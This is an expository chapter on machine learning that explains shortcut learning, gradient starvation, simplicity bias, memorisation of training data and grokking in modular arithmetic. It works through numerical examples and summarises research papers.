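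*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar trade-off from a simplified model of early training. If the shortcut agrees with the answer in a share q of the examples, it leads when its strength multiplied by 2q − 1 exceeds the strength of the core feature. The shortcut therefore has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature at q = 0.9, and more than five times as strong at q = 0.6.

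Hermann and colleagues also trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds images in which the bird indicated the right answer 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the unusual background fell much further than it would for the best classifier. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, this argument is nearly circular, because "availability" here is just a name for whatever predictivity fails to explain. Their next experiment is better evidence, because accuracy on birds with the unusual background rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

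### Gradient starvation

An available feature can also slow the learning of a less available one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

Take a sigmoid unit without a bias, and let the correct answer y be +1 or −1. The intended feature always equals y. The cue is twice as large, +2 or −2, and its sign matches y in 90% of examples. Let u be the weight on the cue and v the weight on the intended feature. The unit's score in favour of the right answer, its margin, is v + 2u on ordinary examples and v − 2u on the exceptions. The error on an example is the probability that the unit gives to the wrong answer, 1/(1 + e^margin). If E₁ is the error on ordinary examples and E₂ the error on exceptions, each training step with a learning rate of 1 makes these changes:

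u rises by 2(0.9E₁ − 0.1E₂)

v rises by 0.9E₁ + 0.1E₂

Starting from zero, training goes like this:

| Step | u (cue) | v (intended) | Error on ordinary examples | Error on exceptions | v in a unit without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
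| 9 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.16 |

After one step, the unit does well on ordinary examples, mostly because of the cue. The next step therefore changes v by only 0.17, compared with 0.38 in a unit without the cue. The unit with the cue gets every exception wrong until step 9, while the unit without it would classify everything correctly after step 1.

The exceptions here keep the gradient from shrinking as much as it otherwise would. If the cue were right in every training example, u would always be twice v, and v would reach only 0.80 after nine steps. On a new item with a misleading cue, the margin would be v − 4v = −3v, so the unit would be wrong however long it trained.

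Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network trained with cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength are coupled. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

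Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence for starvation. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and a network that scored 91.1% in training scored 23.7% when the link between colour and answer was reversed. But a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them, while colour agreed with 80% to 90%. Colour was therefore the better predictor in training, which alone could explain why the network used it.

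Pezeshki and colleagues' proof assumes that the network's internal features barely change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* drops this assumption. It studies a network with a hidden ReLU layer. The intended rule is whether two of the d inputs differ, which no single input reveals, and a third input is the shortcut. At first, the hidden units' responses to the shortcut and to the intended rule both grow exponentially, but the shortcut's head start is larger by a factor of about √d. Once the shortcut fits most examples, the errors shrink and the response to the intended rule almost stops growing. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions, after enough training to have learned the rule if there had been no shortcut.

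With a fixed share of exceptions, the rule can recover. In an idealised version with one hidden unit and a share λ of exceptions, the response to the rule grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is 0.40 for 10% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%. In simulations with enough exceptions, some hidden units did eventually learn the rule, while others kept the shortcut.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, assume that separate parts of the network handle the shortcut and the core feature. From this they prove that training on the whole data set at every step favours the shortcut part, while the randomness of small batches favours the core part. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it.

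### Why a perfect feature can still lose

In the worked example, the intended feature was always right, so the cue had nothing to add. The unit does come to rely on the intended feature in the end, but very slowly. Late in training, each error is close to e^(−margin), and the cue's weight stops changing when

0.9e^(−(v + 2u)) = 0.1e^(−(v − 2u))

This gives e^(4u) = 9, or u ≈ 0.55. v keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the cue's influence relative to the intended feature.

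Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that this slow decline occurs in a class of easy tasks where the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. To test it in larger networks, they included every training image with each value of a cue, so that the cue did not predict the label. They then repeated the images whose cue matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The repeats added no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

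Even unlimited training would not always remove the cue. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually turns its weights towards the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the worked example, that solution does ignore the cue, because any weight on it would lower the margin of the exceptions.

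The result changes if the exceptions happen to be easier. Suppose the intended feature is +1 or −1 on ordinary examples but +4 or −4 on exceptions, and the cue is still +2 or −2. The weights must satisfy

v + 2u ≥ 1 and 4v − 2u ≥ 1

A model that uses only the intended feature needs v = 1, which gives a weight vector of length 1. The shortest solution is v = 0.4 and u = 0.3, with length 0.5. This solution classifies every training example correctly, but if the cue flips on an ordinary item, the margin becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the model gets the item wrong.

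Exceptions tend to be easier in this sense simply because there are fewer of them. Nagarajan and colleagues found that classifying more digit images with a margin of 1 takes a longer weight vector, and they suspect that this is because larger sets contain more hard cases. Using the cue for the majority and the intended features only for the few exceptions is then the shorter solution. For a cue of +1 or −1, they proved that its weight is at least

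1 − 2√(length needed for the exceptions / length needed for all examples)

If that ratio is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the cue then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 negative.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 inputs: a feature of size 1 that was always right, a cue of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, it classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. On data where the cue was right only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy fell below 40%.

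The model fitted most examples with the cue and the exceptions with the noise. This is a form of memorisation, although the model had fewer parameters than examples. This solution also needed smaller weights, because a cue of size 10 produces a margin of 1 with a weight of only 0.1, while the perfect feature needs a weight of 1. In this setting, an available feature is one that produces a large margin with a small weight.

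Puli and colleagues also showed that the preference for large margins causes the problem. If every training example must have exactly the same margin, the 1,000 examples give 1,000 equations for 300 weights, and the only solution uses the perfect feature alone. Their proofs cover only linear models, but the paper reports the same kind of shortcut dependence in neural networks.

### Which cue wins when several fit

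Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the answer perfectly. For example, every object with the first colour also had the first shape. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these features and counted how often the answer followed each one.

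Three kinds of network, each trained from ten random starting points, nearly always followed colour. Two of them scored at the chance level of one third on the other cues. The other network, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, the networks followed size instead. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, the networks relied most on ethnicity. None of these labels alone accounted for the networks' perfect scores on faces that matched the training pattern, so the networks may have used another, unlabelled cue.

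The networks could learn the neglected cues when no other cue predicted the answer. Scimeca and colleagues trained some on data where only orientation was predictive, and compared them with networks that used colour. The loss rose more gently around the colour solutions when the parameters changed, and more of the parameter space seemed to produce such solutions. They argue that cues with a short description correspond to more parameter settings, so training is more likely to reach one of those settings.

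Researchers test shape against texture in a similar way. They give a network an image with the outline of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and check which object it names. Networks trained on ImageNet usually go by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cautions that such tests show only which cue dominates when the two conflict. The network may still represent shape internally and use it on ordinary images.

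### Simplicity bias

The preference for colour is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of network training to find simple functions before complex ones. Simplicity bias is also the usual explanation for why networks generalise. Any learner that generalises has to favour some of the functions that fit its training set over others, and if real rules tend to be simple, a learner that favours simple functions will often find the right one. The same bias leads a network to learn a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the rule.

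Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe both effects with one formula. They treat training as a search for the shortest message that conveys the training answers. For N examples, the cost of a solution is

bits to describe the solution + N × (extra bits per answer)

where the extra bits come from imperfect predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per answer, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 900/0.4 = 2,250 examples, and the rule is cheaper after that. Now add a third solution that also exploits complicated quirks of the places where the data came from. If it takes 9,000 bits and wastes nothing, it becomes the cheapest after 80,000 examples, and it may fail in a new place. Between these two points, simplicity bias protects the rule from the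 more complicated solution. Marty and colleagues trained networks on digits with added colours and watermarks, and found that the networks moved from one kind of feature to the next as the formula predicted.

The formula compares finished solutions and leaves out how long training takes to find them. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that this can matter. The task was to tell whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the input is odd or even, which becomes harder to learn as the input gets longer. With a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) more distinct examples could slow its learning so much that its final accuracy fell. Transformers handled noisy features better than plain networks did, but struggled with complex features, even highly predictive ones. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias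 in transformers. The comparison is confounded because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

Part of the bias comes from the training method. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes how an idealised version of Muon, a newer training method, learns all patterns at the same speed. The paper warns that this may increase reliance on spurious features, because learning simple patterns first can act as a useful curriculum.

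Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the bias through the activation function instead. They defined the function by its values at about 50 points and used an outer training process to adjust those values. This process repeatedly trained a new network with the current function, then changed the function to improve performance on held-out data. The resulting functions could produce simpler or more complex solutions than ReLU does.

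For classifying small images, the search for a better activation function brought little improvement. It started from ReLU and ended at a smooth variant much like GeLU, which is already widely used. The search helped much more when the same networks had to output the digit as a number, a task with sharper jumps between answers. On 16 tabular datasets, it closed the gap between networks and decision trees, which often do better on such data. On addition with remainders, networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner. In these cases, the better networks computed more complex functions, as measured by how much their output varied between training examples. The best level of complexity differed between tabular datasets, and for some, ReLU was already close to it.

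Teney and colleagues also studied shortcuts, using images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, both halves indicated the answer. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, so their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Replacing ReLU with an activation function optimised for the photographs made the networks rely on them much more. But they still did worse than a network trained on data where only the photograph predicted the answer, and with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit.

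The researchers, not the search, determined that the photograph was the better feature to use, because they optimised the activation function on held-back images in which only the photograph predicted the answer. When only the digit predicted the answer in the held-back images, the same method produced a function that favoured the digit.

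## Memorising the training examples

Simplicity bias makes a network favour simple solutions but doesn't prevent it from learning complex ones. When a training set contains no rule and no useful cue, a large enough network can fit it by storing the answer to each item.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image networks on labels that had nothing to do with the images. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and gave every photograph a random class. The networks and training settings stayed the same:

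| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | Real | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | Real | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | Real | 100% | 50.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | Random | 99.3% | 10.6% |

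The networks scored about 10% on new images, the same as guessing, so they learned nothing from the random labels that carried over. Yet they fitted the training set almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. They also fitted the training set when random pixels replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

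Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can give any answers at all to n different inputs of d numbers each. It computes

y(x) = Σ vⱼ max(0, a·x − bⱼ)

All n hidden units share the weights a and differ only in their biases. With a suitable a, every input has a different value of a·x. One can then set the biases so that the input with the smallest value turns on one unit, the next turns on two, and so on. The first output weight sets the answer to the first input, and each later weight corrects the answer to its own input without changing the earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so 103,072 parameters are enough to store all 50,000 labels. Every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

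In the experiment, Small Inception scored 76 points higher on new images when trained with real labels than with random ones. The network and the training method were the same in both cases, so no property of those two alone can explain its success with real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training could reach only simple functions, the training error on random labels should have been high.

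But the capacity to store every label does not determine what a network learns from real data. Small Inception, trained on real labels, classified 86% of new photographs correctly, which it could not have done just by storing the training labels.

### Regular patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real data and noise. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it classified each of 1,000 examples correctly. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When the inputs were noise, the examples differed only about as much as chance would predict. If the network stored examples one by one, we would not expect some to be easier than others,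 so the easy examples probably fit patterns that the network learns within the first pass.

Enlarging the data set also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data, because a new real example partly repeats the information in earlier ones. The researchers searched around each held-out image for a slightly altered version that changed the network's answer. They found far more of these in networks trained on noise, which suggests that those networks had learned more complicated functions. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. Those patterns can include shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

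### Leaving an example out

A network can get a training example right because it stored the answer or because the other examples were enough to work it out. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, separates the two by comparing training with and without the example:

mem(i) = P(right on example i after training on all examples) − P(right on example i after training on all the others)

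The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. A value near 1 means the network gets the example right only after training on it.

The learner that stored 1,000 pairs of numbers in coloured ink says "yes" to any pair it has not seen. If one of the 900 "yes" pairs is left out of training, the learner still gets it right, so each of these pairs has a memorisation value of 0. If one of the 100 "no" pairs is left out, the learner gets it wrong, so each of these has a value of 1. The average is 0.1, which is also the gap between the learner's scores on training pairs (100%) and new ones (90%). Feldman notes that the average memorisation value and this gap are equal in expectation for any learner.

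Measuring memorisation directly, with a standard error of 0.1, takes about 100 training runs per example, or five million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs far fewer. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each image was therefore missing from the training data of hundreds of networks, and they compared those networks with the rest on that image. About 32% of the images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3.

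They also tried a faster method on a smaller data set. They trained the lower layers once on all the data, then retrained only the last layer on each random subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most of the memorisation happens below the last layer.

### When storing an example is the best policy

Feldman argues that a learner sometimes has to memorise training examples to be as accurate as possible. A class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, which differ in species, angle and surroundings. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so some will appear only once in a training set. If nothing else in the data predicts the label of such a picture, the learner has to memorise it to label later pictures of that kind correctly. The learner cannot distinguish these pictures from outliers and labelling errors, so it has to memorise those too.

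The cost of not storing a single example is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind and n is the number of training examples. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of seeing the kind exactly once, so τ is the average of α over the kinds seen once.

Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each one the learner fails to fit lowers accuracy by 0.47/50,000. Fitting none of them lowers accuracy by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten classes, a guess would be right a tenth of the time, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. That is a large loss when even the best possible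 learner has an error of about 15%.

The argument applies only where the rest of the data does not determine the answer. For example, a learner that compares numbers gets rare pairs right without storing any of them. The argument also does not justify storing a wrong label on a picture with many correctly labelled neighbours, since the learner can infer the right answer from the neighbours.

Feldman and Zhang's experiments support the theory, though the effect they measured is modest. Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random 32%. Removing an image also removes its contribution to general patterns, so storage may not account for all of the 3.4 points. More specific evidence comes from 1,641 pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the memorised image clearly raised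 accuracy on the test image. The two images looked alike in most pairs. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts language results as support for it. The survey also cautions that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman by suggesting that a network can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle new combinations.

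### Memory in bits

For language models, one might test for memorisation by checking whether the model can reproduce a training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can produce the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ because it has seen them or because it can multiply. They measure instead how much better the trained model predicts a text x than a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts:

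mem(x) = max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ q(x))

where p is the trained model's probability for the text and q the reference model's. The result is the number of bits that the trained model saves when someone uses it to compress the text.

Researchers measured capacity by training small models on sequences of random tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, giving 64 × 11 = 704 bits per sequence. As the data set grew, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. Across models, the figure was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

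If the figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so it has room for only 0.002 bits per token. It could still have memorised particular passages, but only a tiny part of its training data.

When trained on ordinary text, the small models began to do better on new text only once the data set had outgrown their capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that when a model can no longer store examples separately, it has to share information between them. They also found that models trained on the largest data sets, with all duplicates removed, completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen. Those completions came from general knowledge of language.

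The number of bits memorised per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements of 2 bits when training repeats each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit with 100 repetitions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.8 bits with random labels.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same measure to LoRA adapters and found that they stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter at first. Adding one trained number to scale the network's output scores raised this to 3.23, slightly more than the same adapter stored on a pre-trained network (2.96). So an adapter can store new facts even when the network has no prior knowledge, but a badly set output scale can hide most of that capacity.

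Tan and colleagues also compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on three-digit addition. Both methods brought a small Qwen model to about 94% accuracy, but the model stored roughly 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples under supervised training and about 57 under reinforcement learning. In another task, they planted random two-digit codes among the training answers. With supervised training, the model stored 92% of the information in the codes. With reinforcement learning it stored none, because it hardly ever guessed a code and so was hardly ever rewarded for one.

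### A shortcut with stored exceptions

A network can also combine a shortcut with memorisation. In the ink data set, colour gives the right answer for 980 of the 1,000 items. A learner that uses colour and stores the answers to the other 20 scores 100% in training, 98% on new items from the same source, and 50% when colour no longer predicts the answer. Because its training error is zero, there is no error left for it to reduce by comparing the numbers.

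Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested this by training a linear model with and without the means to memorise. Its inputs included a feature that reliably indicated the answer and a cue that was five times as strong but right only 90% of the time. With only these two inputs, the model used the cue at first, then shifted to the reliable feature because it had no other way to fit the examples where the cue was wrong. When each example also came with its own random numbers, the model used those to fit the exceptions and kept following the cue on new items. Training accuracy was perfect in both cases. The researchers also proved that, for linear models with enough random inputs, the answers to new items approach those of the cue alone.

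Bayat and colleagues conclude that the harm from a spurious correlation comes from its combination with memorisation. This holds in their set-up but is too strong as a general claim. A cue without exceptions, like the location of the stars and moons, leaves nothing to memorise, and a linear model can keep using an imperfect cue simply because the exceptions are easy to classify.

There are signs of stored exceptions in Waterbirds too. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that classified 69.6% of waterbirds on land correctly in training and 57.0% in testing. For landbirds on water, it classified 47.8% correctly in training and 35.7% in testing. On the usual backgrounds, training and test accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points. Switching off at most three of the network's channels changed training accuracy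 by up to 12 points for birds on unusual backgrounds and by at most 2.2 points for birds on the usual ones.

This contrast could be partly because an accuracy near 50% changes more easily than one near 97%. But test accuracy on the unusual backgrounds was also middling, and it stayed fairly stable when the researchers altered the same channels. This suggests that the channels held information about particular training images. The network still misclassified more than half of the training landbirds on water, so it had stored only some of the exceptions.

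Testing on ordinary held-out data may not reveal such a solution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in the regression problems it analyses, the model relies on the cue to some extent when regularisation is set to minimise in-distribution test loss.

### Whether larger networks make it worse

A larger network can store more exceptions, so it might rely on the cue more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, where they weighted the loss so that rare groups counted as much as common ones. On the CelebA portraits, their smallest network got 25.6% of its worst group of test images wrong. Networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors above 60%, though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they trained only a last layer on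 random combinations of features from a frozen network. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% once there were enough combinations to fit every training image.

A small network cannot memorise the rare images, so the weighted loss forces it to find features that work for every group. A large network can drive the loss to zero however the examples are weighted. Training then approaches the max-margin solution, which in a linear model does not depend on the weighting.

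Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the way of fitting the training set that requires storing the fewest examples. Suppose the numbers in the ink data set are so blurred that comparing them gives the wrong answer for 5% of items. A learner that compares the numbers has to store 50 exceptions, while one that uses the ink has to store 20. Now suppose items are discarded at random until each combination of ink and answer has only 10 left. Using the ink still leaves 20 exceptions, but comparing the numbers leaves about 2, so comparing now requires storing fewer examples.

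The same method worked on real images. A large network trained on only 3.4% of CelebA, balanced in this way, had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. In simulations, larger networks also stopped doing worse when the researchers removed the cue or made all groups equally common. Their theorem is less informative about practice because it assumes an almost noiseless cue and at most one exception in 2,001 examples.

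Later work limits the finding to weighted training. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues trained image and language networks of many sizes without weighting, and larger ones did no worse on their worst group. Among pre-trained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on the sentence pairs of MNLI. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who had also found that networks of every size did badly on rare groups without weighting. If a small network already relies on the cue, its accuracy on those groups is low, so making it larger can reduce that accuracy only a little. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses a simplified model with two groups in which larger size can help or harm performance on the minority group, depending on factors such as how much the groups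 differ and how common each one is.

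## From memorised answers to a general procedure

A network that has memorised its training set can later replace the stored answers with a general procedure, even though its training accuracy was already perfect. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, (a + b) mod p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

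### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "grokking" to generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training set. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in missing entries in operation tables. Each number was a separate arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to infer how the numbers were related from the equations alone.

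Their best-known result comes from division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The full table has 9,312 equations, and the network trained on half of them. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, its accuracy was barely above chance until 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to become almost perfect. The loss on the held-back equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, which would normally lead a programmer to stop training.

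The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When the network trained on about 25% to 30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, each percentage point of the table that Power and colleagues removed increased the number of steps it needed to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. On some tables, the network did not generalise within the allotted training. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised up to 95% of the table but still could not fill in the rest.

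Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, helped the most. It more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes tested.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but took around 10,000 passes through them to reach nearly 100% test accuracy.

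The network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The first layer of weights turns a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last weights give every possible answer c a score:

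cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer. Whole turns of the circle don't change an angle, so the procedure needs no separate step to divide by p.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 6 becomes 308.6, which add up to 462.9. Removing a full turn leaves 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The scores for three frequencies are:

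| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but the margin can be small. With p = 113, the closest wrong answers score 0.998. These wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding up several frequencies widens the gap. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

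The researchers tested whether the network computes its answers this way by removing parts of the calculation. The MLP's output affects the answer scores almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Removing those ten directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also clearly worsened performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The loss was already so small that lowering it makes no practical difference to accuracy, but the drop shows that the network did not need the rest.

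Other networks can learn the same procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can make networks solve modular addition in qualitatively different ways.

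### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for the procedure earlier in training. They measured the loss with only those frequencies kept, to see how well the procedure worked by itself. They also removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, to see how much the network still relied on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but the network was building the general procedure and relying on it more and more for the training pairs. The test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared.

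So the jump in test accuracy comes well after the network has begun to learn the procedure. Until the jump, the stored answers presumably interfere with the network's output on new pairs. The researchers could not have used these measurements to predict the jump, because they had to take the frequencies from the finished network.

### Why weight decay favours the procedure

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by the size of the weights. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

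cross-entropy + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights. The cheapest solution is the one that reaches a given confidence with the smallest weights.

Each memorised example adds to the network's sum of squared weights, whereas a general procedure adds the same amount however many examples it covers. Suppose each stored example adds 1 and the procedure adds 1,500. The procedure then gives the smaller sum once there are more than 1,500 examples. Grokking also requires the network to learn the procedure more slowly than it memorises. In a simplified model with both solutions built in, Varma and colleagues found that the delay before generalisation disappeared when both were equally quick to learn.

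To test the theory, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on large parts of the real table. To reach a given confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, and the others did not.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a procedure it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued on only part of it. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to near zero, although the networks had seen nothing new or contradictory. The size below which this happened was the same for every strength of weight decay, as expected if the strength scales the penalty on both solutions equally. This result is the best evidence for the theory, because few people would have expected it otherwise.

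They also trained 200 networks near the critical size, and at least six settled at an intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it.

### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in the run that took nearly a million steps. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards small weights, though less strongly than weight decay does.

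Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose a different cause. If a network's weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, its output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

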